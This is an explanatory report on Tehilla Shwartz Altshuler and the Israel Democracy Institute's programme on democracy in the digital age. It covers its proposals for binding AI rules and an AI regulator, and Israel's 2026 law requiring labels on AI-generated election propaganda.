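# Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler and the Israel Democracy Institute's work on technology and democracy

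## Who Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler is and how the programme works

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler is an Israeli scholar of technology law and policy. She is a senior fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), a policy research institute in Jerusalem, where she heads the programme on democracy in the information age. It also appears on IDI's English pages as Democracy in the Digital Age. The programme's researchers study how digital technology affects Israeli politics and civil rights, and draft rules in response. They can't make or enforce rules themselves, so they try to persuade ministers, legislators and officials to adopt their proposals.

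She holds a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, according to her official biography, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*. An older biography, the Jerusalem Press Club's *Tehilla Schwartz Alstshuler*, dates the doctorate to 2004 and lists visiting posts at Brandeis in 2007–2008 and at Harvard in 2009–2010. During 2011, according to the same biography, she ran the research department of the Second Authority for Television and Radio, which regulates commercial broadcasting. She now wants Israel to set up a regulator for AI as well.

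Her books and studies cover media policy, privacy, cyber regulation, social media and, since *Humans, Machines and the State* (2023), AI. Outside the institute or alongside her work there, she wrote the code of journalistic ethics for the public broadcaster Kan, led the team that drafted a new privacy law in 2018–2019, and since 2023 has overseen the ethics tribunal of the Journalists' Association.

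### From media reform to AI

In the early 2010s Shwartz Altshuler headed two IDI projects, one on media reform and one on open government, the idea that citizens should be able to see and use the information the state holds. In *Open Government Policy in Israel in the Digital Age*, she proposed that ministries first publish data in open, reusable formats, then involve the public in decisions, and finally standardise their systems so they could share information. She expected trouble from officials and politicians who disliked transparency, from outdated legislation, and from a public that might not care to take part.

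The media project still exists as part of the larger programme. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Media Reform*, the project's researchers helped officials design the new public broadcasting authority and worked on reforming Israel's censorship rules.

Surveillance became a major subject for the Israel Democracy Institute's Democracy in the Digital Age Program during the pandemic. From mid-March 2020 the government had the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, use its database of phone metadata to trace coronavirus carriers and the people near them. The programme published many articles opposing this and a comparison of what other democracies were doing. After reports that the police had used spyware made by the Israeli company NSO, it called for an independent commission to monitor online surveillance. Its earlier work on platforms covered a bill on removing posts from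 social networks and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data.

Much of the programme's work is now on AI, but it still covers its older subjects. In 2025, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Report*, the programme finished a proposal for regulating social media platforms and began a study of how AI changes relations between managers and workers. It also completed a study with the Jewish aid organisation JDC on how to protect children, older adults, Arab citizens and the ultra-Orthodox from new risks, and was still giving legal opinions on a broadcasting bill.

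The programme has a small team. Its page on the Israel Democracy Institute's website lists two people besides Shwartz Altshuler. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz is a senior researcher whose doctorate compared cybersecurity regulation in the United States and England, and Zohar Gofen is a lawyer and research assistant. Asaf Wiener and Guy Lurie are listed with the media project, but Lurie now works in another IDI programme, according to the institute's Hebrew staff list (*צוות המכון*). Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor-Hershkovitz also wrote a journal article with two outside collaborators, Romi Mikulinsky and Boris Müller, on governing spaces that mix the physical and the digital. SciPost's *Internet Policy Review* listing dates the article to November 2025.

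### The institute behind the programme

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) was founded in 1991. It describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan "think-and-do tank" with five research centres, and its stated purpose is to strengthen the values and institutions of Israel "as a Jewish and democratic state" (Israel Democracy Institute, 2026). The programme is part of the centre for democratic values and institutions. Yohanan Plesner has been IDI's president since 2014. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Yohanan Plesner*, the annual budget nearly doubled under him and the institute expanded its government relations arm.

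The Israel Democracy Institute reported revenue of about $13.4 million for 2025, in accounts not yet audited. Unrestricted grants made up 54 per cent of it and grants for particular purposes 42 per cent. The donors are mostly American foundations and families, with the Marcus Foundation at the head of the list. There is no separate figure for the programme, but the centre that houses it spent $1.9 million. The institute spent more, $2.3 million, on government relations and communications combined, as one might expect of an organisation that wants its research to change laws.

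People disagree about whether IDI is nonpartisan. In *I visited the most vilified think tank in Israel* (2023), an Israel Hayom columnist defended the Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative rival, and wrote that IDI, by contrast, seemed to have a single outlook to promote. Haim Ramon, a former Labor politician and cabinet minister, went much further in *How the Israel Democracy Institute abandoned both Israel and democracy*, arguing that IDI changes its positions to suit whoever opposes Benjamin Netanyahu. His main example was a 2022 plan to make governments harder to topple, which he said IDI dropped once Netanyahu's camp won that year's election. He also objected to the political ties of senior staff and to a conference where he could find no conservative among some 40 speakers.

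Jesse Ferris, IDI's vice president for strategy, replied late in 2025 in *Strengthening democracy and defending the Jewish state*. He traced the electoral plan to proposals from before the 2015 election, which grew out of conversations with Netanyahu. He added that the changes would have applied only after the following election, so they could not have helped anyone in 2022, and that they are still available to any party. He answered the charge about conferences by saying that IDI had hosted Bezalel Smotrich, the far-right finance minister, at the height of the fight over the courts, and that anti-government protesters had stormed the hall.

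Ferris has the stronger argument about the electoral plan, since a proposal worked out with Netanyahu would be an odd way to attack him. But Ferris did not answer one of Ramon's sharper points. Ramon wrote that IDI had for years stressed ministers' direct oversight of the Shin Bet, then defended the independence of the agency's head when Netanyahu's government dismissed him. IDI's funding does little to settle the dispute. Ramon put foreign donations at nearly 85 per cent of its income in 2024, which fits IDI's own figures for 2018, when it raised $1.6 million of its $11.1 million in Israel. But he concedes that the biggest donor leans right.

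IDI is probably best described as independent of any party, though it has political opponents. It fought openly and at length against the Netanyahu government's plan to weaken the courts. According to IDI's *מומחים 2016* (2016), its president sat in the Knesset for the centrist Kadima party until 2013. Neither Ramon nor Ferris discusses AI regulation, but the programme needs votes and signatures from politicians whom IDI has publicly accused of endangering democracy, which is unlikely to make its work easier.

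### The bodies it has to persuade

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has a single chamber of 120 members. A government bill usually starts in a ministry, which publishes a draft, called a memorandum, for public comment. After ministers approve it, the bill goes to the Knesset for a first vote, then to a committee, then back for the second and third votes that make it law. In committee, members work through the text clause by clause, and ministry lawyers and outside experts can speak. Most of the programme's chances to change a bill's wording come during the comment period and the committee stage.

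The ministries that matter most for technology are the Ministry of Justice, which drafts and vets legislation, and the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, which has led AI policy. The Privacy Protection Authority, a unit of the justice ministry, enforces the privacy law against companies and public bodies.

The Central Elections Committee runs national elections. Its members are mostly delegates of the Knesset parties, but a Supreme Court justice chairs it and can order unlawful election propaganda removed. Justice Noam Sohlberg was the chair in 2026. Unlike most of the people the programme tries to reach, the chair can issue orders during a campaign without waiting for new legislation, but only under existing law.

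### The programme's tools

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) describes its method as research, then debate among the people concerned, then a push for adoption. Its Hebrew annual report for 2025, *הדוח השנתי*, gives a slightly different order, in which researchers consult partners in government at the start, while they are still mapping the problem. Consulting early makes it more likely that someone in a ministry will want the result, but researchers who ask officials what is feasible may end up proposing what officials were ready to do anyway.

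Books are the programme's slowest tool. *Humans, Machines and the State*, published in July 2023, made an extended case in Hebrew for regulating AI. A book has room for definitions, objections and foreign regulatory models, and later papers can draw on it for years. However, few legislators will read one, and a text on AI quickly goes out of date.

A short policy paper can directly address the officials who have to act. Shwartz Altshuler's *מדריך לאימוץ טכנולוגיות חדשות על ידי רשויות השלטון בישראל* (December 2024) is a guide to adopting new technologies for public authorities, with a downloadable questionnaire. A municipality or ministry could start using it immediately, without any change in the law, but no authority is obliged to use it.

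Written opinions are closer to lawmaking. In 2025 the programme submitted opinions on the draft Broadcast Media Bill, Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi's proposal to overhaul the media market, and its researchers took part in the Knesset's deliberations. Such an opinion addresses a specific text while it can still be changed, and it can give a committee member a legal argument or an example from abroad that they lack.

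It can do much less against a determined majority. The Israel Democracy Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) describes an example from another part of the institute. In a campaign over several bills that year, IDI sent more than 20 opinions to the Knesset and ministries, and its people attended more than 50 Knesset sessions. A bill that would have let the Knesset overrule the Supreme Court did not pass. The Nation-State Law, which defines Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, passed without the guarantee of equality that IDI wanted, although legislators deleted several of the clauses it had opposed. IDI credits itself with a share in both outcomes, alongside politicians and other organisations, but its account does not show how large that share was.

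It is also hard to tell how much Shwartz Altshuler influenced what happened to the bill on social media posts, known as the Facebook Bill. She wrote a policy statement before a ministerial committee discussed it, warning of disproportionate censorship. Netanyahu later decided to reconsider the bill, and the Israel Democracy Institute applauded him. Her statement may have contributed to his decision, but he could have had many other reasons.

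In late 2025, researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) began meeting with party leaders, Knesset and government staff, and representatives of the Central Elections Committee about the coming election. Meetings let researchers hear objections that officials would never put in writing and find out which official actually decides. IDI's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* (2026) records more than 60 meetings and three reports for the first half of 2026.

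Those numbers measure activity. They count a meeting the same way whether or not an official rewrote a rule afterwards, and outsiders seldom learn which happened. They also cover the whole institute, whose election work also dealt with policing at polling stations and disputes over results, and they come from a brochure in which IDI asks readers for support. In the same brochure, IDI claims some concrete results, including a requirement in a proposed elections law to label AI-generated material. Readers can check these claims against what the Knesset and the committee did.

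The larger totals for 2025 need the same caution. The Israel Democracy Institute counted 668 meetings, 163 appearances before Knesset committees, and 159 publications and opinions across all its subjects. The Hebrew edition also lists 15 cases in which it helped draft legislation and policy. That figure is probably more informative, though a draft may not become law.

Newspaper articles are the quickest and most public tool. They can bring a subject to voters' attention and make it awkward for a minister to stay silent, but nobody has to answer them. Shwartz Altshuler contributes monthly to *TheMarker*, a business publication, and has used the press both to argue for rules and to defend the institute. In *The Jerusalem Post* on May 7, 2014, she answered two critics who had accused IDI of fighting to save Channel 10, a commercial television station, while neglecting *Makor Rishon*, a struggling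 right-wing newspaper. She replied that the institute had backed the paper in interviews, petitions and Facebook posts (Shwartz Altshuler, 2014, *IDI*). She also promised to fight a bill aimed at *Israel Hayom*, a free daily. A columnist for that paper complained about IDI nine years later.

She signed that article alone but wrote "we" throughout and set out what IDI supported. An opinion piece under her name can therefore express her own view, the institute's position or a mix of the two, and the wording is often the only guide.

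## The proposal for an AI regulator and binding AI rules

On 30 October 2022 Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published draft principles for AI policy and invited comments. The minister wrote in her covering letter that no Israeli government had put such principles to the public before, and she named risks ranging from privacy violations and cyberattacks to unlawful discrimination. The ministry proposed to handle these risks with soft regulation, meaning non-binding ethical principles, guidelines and voluntary standards. It advised against a general AI law "at this stage". If binding rules proved necessary, the existing authority in each field, such as health or banking, would write them, an approach called sectoral regulation. The alternative, across-the-board regulation, applies one set of AI rules to every field.

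Shwartz Altshuler replied on 24 December in an opinion addressed to legal officials at the innovation and justice ministries. She signed it for the programme at the Israel Democracy Institute, together with the lawyers Amir Cahane and Gadi Perl and with Ori Freiman of McMaster University in Canada. The four welcomed the draft and called it thorough. They said little about its ethical principles and concentrated on the decision not to go beyond them.

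### The case against relying on goodwill

A company may happily follow ethical principles that also suit its business, such as reliability and security, since customers don't want unstable products. But the principle of equality may not suit its business. The four gave the example of a firm whose credit-scoring system is a "black box", meaning outsiders can't see how it reaches a score. Such a firm could profit from sorting customers by characteristics that the law forbids it to use, and a voluntary code would let the firm decide whether to do so.

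They used facial recognition as their real-world example. In 2020 several large companies, including Microsoft and IBM, held back from supplying it to police. Clearview AI, a smaller company built around the technology, kept selling, and by 2021 police in at least 24 countries had used its products. Some companies restrained themselves without a law, but one willing supplier was enough to undo much of the effect. The four also worried about "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty discussions of ethics to delay effective rules.

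They then argued that Israel couldn't properly discuss which uses of AI to forbid until it committed to legislation. They thought a use could be banned because it violates rights too severely or because the technology isn't mature enough. Their example of immature technology was emotion recognition, which the British privacy regulator had warned against that October. A ban on immature technology could be lifted once the evidence improved. They added that regulatory sandboxes, which excuse companies from certain rules while they test a product, offer little to companies that have no binding rules to be excused from.

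This part of the argument is slightly overstated. A privacy or banking regulator can forbid some practices under its existing powers, without an AI law. But no single regulator can ban a practice such as social scoring (rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour) in every field.

### The digital backyard

The European Union had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and other countries were drafting their own rules. The four warned that without rules of its own, Israel could become a "backyard" where companies develop and test systems that other countries forbid. Israeli exporters would have to meet foreign standards anyway, but Israelis would have weaker protection from systems built for the home market.

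They had some evidence for this. A 2022 study by Elad Yom-Tov and Yishai Ofran linked new data protection laws in Europe and California to a shift of clinical trials towards countries with weaker protection. Another example was Israel's binary options industry, which sold risky financial bets to investors abroad until the Knesset made the business a crime. They also cited a plan, which the Privacy Protection Authority had weighed earlier in 2022, to place special duties on Israeli databases for information from Europe. Europeans' data would then have been better protected in Israel than Israelis' own. None of these cases is about AI, and the clinical trials study found only an association. Still, the privacy plan shows that Israeli officials had seriously considered the kind of double standard the four feared.

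Their remedy was for Israel to adopt, at the very least, the prohibitions in the European proposal. They singled out two:

- real-time biometric identification, such as matching faces in a street against a database, for law enforcement;
- social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf.

The European list also covered systems that use subliminal techniques to exploit human weaknesses. The four would have allowed exceptions only for national security, and only if the security services used the systems proportionately and according to need. In one respect this was stricter than the European draft, which also let police use live biometric identification to find missing children or suspects in serious crimes.

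The security exception is probably the weakest part of the proposal, and the four came close to admitting it a few pages later. They wrote that Israeli privacy law already tends to exempt security bodies, and that the state had used counter-terrorism tools on civilians during the pandemic. They warned officials not to label ordinary problems as security matters, because the security services' systems could then spread into civilian life. Yet they named no one outside those services who would decide whether a use was proportionate.

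### What else the opinion asked for

The ministry's draft covered only private companies. The four thought this was a mistake because public bodies already used learning systems and could use them to allocate welfare, assess taxes or enforce the law. The two sectors also affect each other. A government that writes standards into its tenders pushes suppliers to meet them everywhere, and government offices also use products made for private customers.

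In the second half of the opinion, the four argued that the Ministry of Justice should take over writing the rules, because the innovation ministry exists to help industry advance. They objected to treating AI as a "bubble" separate from existing law on privacy, cybersecurity, competition, consumer protection and election propaganda. Whether or not a general AI law passed, they wanted the government to start updating the laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and public procurement, with the justice ministry in charge and a timetable for finishing.

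They also asked regulators to look at where a system's data came from. Suppose a company trains a model abroad on data from a Chinese social scoring scheme, then sells it in Israel. Should Israel allow the product, given that the company collected no data there? The four compared this to a criminal court deciding whether to use intelligence that another country obtained by torture. They didn't answer the question, but they were right that a law about how companies use AI could easily fail to cover it.

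They wanted both sectoral and across-the-board regulation. A general law could require a register of AI systems, make chatbots identify themselves, oblige publishers to disclose AI-generated text and images, and set the prohibitions. Sectoral rules could be more precise, and people in each field could help write them. But sectoral rules alone might contradict one another on the same technology or leave some systems with no regulator.

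The disagreement with the ministry is therefore narrower than it first looks. The four accepted that a general law might have to wait and were willing to use soft regulation in the meantime, but they rejected it as a permanent arrangement.

### The book's plan for a regulator

Seven months later, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler (2023) gave the fullest version of the proposal in *Human, Machine, State*, which sets out a general framework and the design of an institution. (IDI also gives the book's English title as *Humans, Machines and the State*.) The book carries a notice that its views aren't necessarily the institute's, so the recommendations are Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler's own.

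The proposal combines ethical principles, rights and legislation. The principles set the direction, and the rights, some of them new, would protect people about whom algorithms make decisions. Legislation would make the duties enforceable, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies' goodwill. The proposal puts protecting basic rights ahead of promoting innovation or making public services more efficient, and it gives democracy similar weight, even if this somewhat slows technological progress.

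The rules would cover every stage of a system's life, from defining the problem through data collection, training and testing to use. A principle such as fairness requires different checks at each stage, as examples from *A Guide for the Adoption of New Technologies by Local Government* (Shwartz Altshuler and Perl, 2024) show. A database about education may be skewed because all the data came from one school. Engineers who compress data to make a model faster may make it less accurate for small groups. A court may set sentences using a model that was trained only to predict reoffending. A regulator who checked only the database would miss the last two problems. Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler also want monitoring to continue once a system is in use, because learning systems can change as they take in feedback from users.

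Their risk test has two parts. An assessor first asks how dangerous the system is when it works as designed. The assessor then asks how closely the system's results match its task, and so how much harm it might cause outside its intended role.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a welfare agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are cheating. It buys a system that ranks claimants by their risk of fraud, and officials hold up payments to the top 1,000 while they investigate. The system catches 150 cheats, but 850 honest people also wait for their money. Suppose also that a minority makes up a fifth of the claimants and cheats at the same rate as everyone else, but accounts for half of those 850 people. Then about 22 per cent of the minority's honest claimants have their payments held up, compared with about 5 per cent of other honest claimants. All this harm belongs to the first part of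 the test, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

In the second part, the assessor considers what might happen beyond the plan. Busy officials might start refusing claims because of a high rank, although the agency bought the system only to decide whom to check. Another department might ask for the rankings. The agency might also retrain the system on its own investigations. Because the agency looks for fraud mainly among the people the system picked out, the new data would seem to confirm the old ranking.

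The answers should determine whether the agency trains or uses the system and, if so, how much documentation, auditing and security are needed. In this case an assessor might allow a small trial, forbid officials from stopping payments based on the ranking alone, and require monthly figures on false alarms in each group. Another assessor might reject the system outright. The test is good at revealing harms that an accuracy figure would hide, but it doesn't define how much harm is too much.

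Other governments leave less of that choice to judgment. Canada uses a scored questionnaire to place each automated decision system on one of four levels, which determines the safeguards it needs. The final European act lists about twenty kinds of high-risk system, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. A list is easier to enforce, but it can miss a dangerous use that nobody thought to include. Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler describe risk management for algorithms as still in its infancy.

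The new regulator would set policy on AI products, guide the sectoral regulators to keep their rules consistent, and take direct responsibility for fields without a regulator. It would also comment on government tenders for AI and present its views to the Knesset and the courts. Most of this work would be advisory, and the existing regulators would keep their enforcement powers. Keeping those powers in place should make the plan cheaper and less threatening to them than a large new agency.

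For at least the first few years, the regulator would be a unit inside the Regulatory Authority, a government body concerned with the quality of regulation across ministries. Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler wanted the government to fund the unit by resolution, without waiting for an AI law, and to staff it with technical experts as well as lawyers. This is a practical way to start, but imposing new duties on private companies would normally take legislation, so in fields with no existing regulator the unit might have had responsibility without much power.

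They proposed a "pre-regulatory ecosystem" for the period before a law was passed. Regulators would publish guidelines, companies would follow them because they expected the eventual law to be similar, and courts could draw on them in deciding disputes. Companies would report back on what worked. The plan's weakness is that if companies stop expecting a law, the guidelines will again depend on goodwill, which was the original complaint.

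### Transparency and the questionnaire for public bodies

Some AI systems produce results that can't be explained, even to a person who has lost a benefit and wants to know why. In 2022, Perl and Shwartz Altshuler proposed a model of algorithmic transparency for such systems. It keeps the ordinary duty to explain a decision where possible, and otherwise requires the operator to meet that duty in another way suited to what the technology can do. The model aims to avoid both secrecy and a blanket ban on systems whose results can't be explained. Perl's related work, *A Review of Existing Interpretations and a Proposed Novel AI Technology-Specific Interpretation*, traces the idea of transparency back to administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers.

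The 2024 guide gives a better idea of what a substitute might look like. Public bodies would have to say whether a system can explain its decisions or, if not, whether statistics can validate its results. They would also have to say whether they could give the public or a court a document to that effect. In the benefits example, the agency might publish error rates for each group of claimants. These would help a court judge whether the system is fair overall, but would be much less useful to a claimant who wants to know what went wrong in one case, so the model makes most sense alongside a right of appeal to a human official.

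Shwartz Altshuler and Perl built the guide around four cases, three of them failures:

- a system for rating teachers in the United States, which led to unlawful dismissals;
- the Israeli police's use of the Pegasus spyware;
- an AI system at Ben Gurion Airport that picked out passengers for drug searches;
- facial recognition in the Netherlands, the one success.

They concluded that the failures happened because officials had mistaken a new kind of power for an upgrade to an existing one, and they found no corruption. The police, for example, thought of Pegasus as a way to extend wiretapping to internet calls, but it could remotely copy everything on a person's phone, which no ordinary Israeli police force had been able to do before.

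The remedy is a "risk and disruption" questionnaire, which Shwartz Altshuler (2024) released on 1 December, five months after the guide. As the guide sets it out, officials who want to buy a system must answer questions on six subjects:

- whether it gives the authority a power it didn't have before;
- whether it changes who makes decisions;
- which human rights it affects, and how badly;
- whether anyone can explain or challenge its results;
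- which groups will feel its effects most;
- what happened when other authorities used it.

The authority's lawyers then decide whether the answers are worrying enough to justify calling a forum of outside experts and government bodies, including the Privacy Protection Authority. The forum can't veto a purchase, but the authority must give written reasons if it rejects the forum's advice. Officials check the system again before full use and once more about a year later. The head of the ministry has to sign at the first of these checks.

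The later checks improve on a single approval because operators often drift from the original purpose. The first step looks less reliable, since the unit that wants the technology fills in the questionnaire with the purchasing department, and the authority's own lawyers decide whether to go further. Shwartz Altshuler and Perl themselves attribute the failures partly to authorities' reliance on lawyers who didn't understand what the technology could do. They also propose sending a copy to the justice ministry, which could catch some mistakes if its staff have time to read it.

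### The government's choice and the law in late 2026

The government again chose sectoral regulation and soft tools over a general law in its final policy, which the innovation and justice ministries published jointly in December 2023. The main arguments for this approach are flexibility and innovation. In 2022 officials couldn't yet tell which uses of AI would need which rules, and a banking supervisor understands lending better than a new AI agency would. Guidelines are also much easier to correct than a statute, and a badly drafted general law could burden harmless products along with dangerous ones.

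Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler had answered this approach in the book, five months before the final text came out. They argued that clear rules help companies by giving them certainty, and that early rules meet less resistance because companies have not yet put much money into a product. They accept waiting where it is wiser. They also favor basing laws on general principles instead of particular technologies, so that the laws go out of date more slowly. This could reduce the certainty they want to give companies, since a company may find a general principle harder to follow than a specific rule.

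Europe's experience supports both sides. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them before the act passed in 2024. An Israeli law copied from the proposal in 2022 would soon have needed amending. But the act's prohibitions, the part that the 2022 opinion most strongly recommended Israel copy, have been easier to put into practice than the heavier duties for high-risk systems. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027.

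Israel has no general AI law, no statutory list of prohibited AI uses and no regulator of the kind the book describes. The Knesset's 2026 law on deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings or images) covers only election campaigns. In 2024 the Knesset passed a major reform of the privacy law, which was on the opinion's list of laws to update. But that reform had been in preparation for years, so it is hard to credit the opinion with it. The justice ministry's name is on the 2023 policy, but this is at most a partial success, because the four had wanted the ministry to take over the work from the innovation ministry.

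Meanwhile, public bodies are already adopting AI. State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman (2026), who audits the government, published answers from 70 ministries, hospitals, cities and other bodies about where they stood in December 2025. Only 18 per cent had adopted an AI strategy or policy, although another 56 per cent were working on one, and about a third had no internal guidelines for using AI tools. About one in seven had systems in which AI makes decisions. Asked about the main risks, 74 per cent named information security, while between 7 and 12 per cent named each of the risks to transparency, fairness and public trust. The answers are self-reported and can't show whether any particular system harmed anyone, but they suggest that most public bodies aren't thinking much about the dangers the programme has concentrated on.

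The 2022 opinion included a request that people should know when they are talking to a machine. Among bodies that use chatbots or other automated systems to answer the public, 39 per cent told the comptroller that they don't inform people of this in advance. Requiring disclosure would cost little and would hardly threaten innovation, yet three years of soft regulation had not made it standard across the public sector. Englman called for a common government framework with uniform policy, a dedicated budget, and legal and ethical guidelines. About 80 per cent of the bodies asked for a dedicated budget to speed up their use of AI, and 26 per cent asked for legal support.

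## Limits on AI-generated election propaganda

Israel has no general AI law, but in July 2026 the Knesset passed a binding rule on AI in election campaigns. Campaigns must now label material that software has created or materially altered if voters could mistake it for a real recording. Shwartz Altshuler had wanted a stricter rule, and earlier that year she doubted that the Knesset would pass anything in time.

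### The dangers she described

Social networks find fake grassroots campaigns partly by looking for accounts that post the same text. A language model can write dozens of versions of one message. In Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI’s potential to disrupt Israel’s next election* (December 2025), Shwartz Altshuler warned that the networks don't detect that slightly different versions come from the same campaign.

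She also expected campaigns to tailor messages to an individual's fears, anger or hopes. In *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI*, an Israel Democracy Institute opinion piece, she wrote that machines can now infer emotional states from a picture of a face, which would make such messages more precise. That claim is probably the weakest part of her account, because in 2022 she and her colleagues had used emotion recognition as their example of a technology that wasn't mature enough to use.

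Shwartz Altshuler worried about chatbots because people trust them. She thought Israelis would ask them whether to vote and for whom, and she cited a survey in which 85 per cent of Israelis had used ChatGPT. People had already created fake news sites and Reddit posts to push chatbots abroad towards pro-Israel answers, and campaigns could try the same on Israeli voters.

Her last worry was the "liar's dividend", a term coined by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once people know that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found in experiments that such denials protect politicians against written reports of a scandal, but hardly against video.

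Yuval Dror, a former dean of media studies, told Jewish Insider that he doubted fake pictures and videos would matter much. He thought viewers usually recognise AI video, and that AI would mainly save campaigns money on actors and agencies. He worried more about AI-written posts that make a few activists look like a mass movement.

The research on recognition mostly contradicts him. In an opinion sent to the Knesset in June, the Israel Democracy Institute (2026) cited a study in which people identified synthetic images correctly only 52 to 54 per cent of the time (guessing would give about 50). In another study, listeners who knew to expect fakes and had heard examples detected only 73 per cent of them.

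AI-generated propaganda can fool people more easily than it can change their votes. In a July 2026 audit of foreign influence online, State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman cited British research on the 2024 American election. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had significantly affected the result, but they did find confusion about which election content was authentic.

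### The Bennett and Lapid image

In January 2026 Likud, Netanyahu's party, posted a fabricated image of the opposition leaders Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid alongside the leaders of the Arab parties. It implied a political partnership that didn't exist. Bennett's campaign complained to the police, and Lapid's wrote to the chair of the Central Elections Committee.

Shwartz Altshuler called both steps largely symbolic. In her response, the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*, she found the other remedies inadequate too. She doubted that a labelling law could still pass. A month earlier, she had told Jewish Insider that the coalition had no motivation to pass one and that courts usually let new election laws apply only after the next election. Even if a law did pass, a generic label saying "created using artificial intelligence"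 wouldn't tell voters whether the background or the people were fake. The platforms were also unreliable, since studies had found that they properly labelled fewer than a third of AI-generated images and videos.

Section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law forbids unfair interference with a rival's campaign. Shwartz Altshuler wanted a rule that using any AI-generated depiction of a rival as election propaganda breaches this section. Parties could still publish AI images of their own candidates, though she thought this deeply problematic.

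Bennett's party petitioned Justice Noam Sohlberg, the committee's chair. He dismissed its first petition on 29 January because the party hadn't given Likud prior notice, and granted the second on 12 February. According to *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, an account by the law firm S. Horowitz, he found no proof that AI had made the image. The party had brought no expert opinion, and the picture had no features peculiar to AI. He still held that Likud had breached Section 13, partly because the image looked authentic.

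Likud had to remove it from all its accounts and pay 8,500 shekels in costs, Israel National News reported. Sohlberg refused to order a correction because the petitioning party had waited a week to file and a correction might revive the story. He also refused to impose a general labelling duty before the legislature had a chance to act.

The ruling removed the image, but it applied a different test from hers. Her ban depends on how a picture was made. Bennett's party couldn't prove that AI had made this one, so it might well have lost under a rule limited to AI. Sohlberg considered whether the picture was likely to deceive voters, a test that also covers ordinary photo editing but not obvious caricature. He added that a clear notice that the image was unreal could have prevented a near-certain deception. That remark seemed to leave campaigns free to fabricate any image, provided they labelled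 it.

### The June opinion and the law that followed

By June the Knesset was considering a bill of special arrangements for the coming election, such as polling stations for evacuees. The bill also included a duty to label AI-generated content. Guy Lurie, Shwartz Altshuler, the research fellow Assaf Shapira and the lawyer Noa Geshen signed IDI's opinion of 21 June. Writing for the institute, they called labelling essential, at least for parties and candidates during an election. They also stressed that a label neither forbids AI nor limits what a party may say. This was a much milder position than the complete ban Shwartz Altshuler had asked for in January.

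The bill required a label on election propaganda that was created or materially changed by "digital means" if it showed or voiced a person, place, event, document or object in a way that could pass for an original recording.

The four thought this too broad to enforce. They pointed out that "digital means" covered all software, so even a Word document might qualify. This objection is a little unfair, since a typed leaflet would rarely meet the second condition. Their stronger objection is that the law doesn't define "election propaganda", so a voter who innocently shared a video might have to comply. They preferred "election advertisement", which the Knesset had defined in 2022 to cover paid content and anything published by candidates, parties or people working for them.

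In their version, an advertisement needed a label only if an "AI system" had created or materially altered it and a reasonable person might assume otherwise. A campaign could correct spelling, translate, remove background noise or adjust the lighting without a label. It would need a label if it swapped a face or voice, added a person or an event, or changed what somebody said. The file would also have to record which tool had made the content and when, so that software could detect it.

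They anticipated two objections. One was that people remove labels when they forward a video. The four replied that people can also crop the sponsor's name from an election poster, and nobody thinks this is a reason to stop requiring the name. The other came from a 2026 study, which found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. They answered that labels exist to inform voters, whether or not voters then change their minds. That is a reasonable defence of transparency, but it does little to reassure someone whose main fear is deception. However, the study tested written arguments about policy, and a label might matter more on a fake scene, which persuades people because they believe it happened.

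The Knesset passed the law on 16 July. Israel National News reported that the labelling duty lapses a year after election day. Shwartz Altshuler's forecast was wrong, as was her expectation that a new rule would have to wait for the following election.

The law also kept the phrase "digital means" instead of adopting IDI's "AI system". This was probably the better choice, because IDI's wording would have required a party complaining about an unlabelled fake to show that AI was involved, which Bennett's party had failed to do.

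### What the label must look like

Sohlberg issued detailed rules on 26 July, and they apply to material first published from that day, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*. Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* that a campaign can comply in two ways. It can attach a written notice saying that the content, or a specific part of it, was digitally created or materially altered. Or it can use one of two standard symbols, one for content made wholly or mostly by digital means and the other for materially altered content.

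The notice must be in the same language as the content, in a clear font that contrasts strongly with a plain background. In an audio clip, a speaker must read it at the beginning and end. In a video, it must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least 5 per cent of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater.

For a video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 5 per cent of the height is 54 pixels and 5 per cent of the width is 96, so the letters must be at least 96 pixels high, almost 9 per cent of the picture's height. The same video turned upright for a phone also needs 96-pixel letters, but is only 1,080 pixels wide. If letters are on average about half as wide as they are high, a line holds about 22 characters. A full sentence would take several lines, and the rules don't allow a condensed font, so many campaigns would probably prefer the symbol.

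The written notice largely meets Shwartz Altshuler's objection to generic labels, because a campaign can use it to identify the fabricated part. Had Likud labelled its January image this way, voters could have learned that the meeting was invented. The symbols only separate created content from altered content, a distinction that IDI had suggested in an appendix to its opinion. A viewer who sees the "altered" symbol doesn't know whether somebody changed the wall behind Bennett or the people beside him. Campaigns may choose either method, so the rules only partly meet her objection.

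A campaign that follows the rules is presumed to have met the labelling duty, but other legal duties still apply, including Section 13.

### Smotrich's handshake and Eisenkot's soldiers

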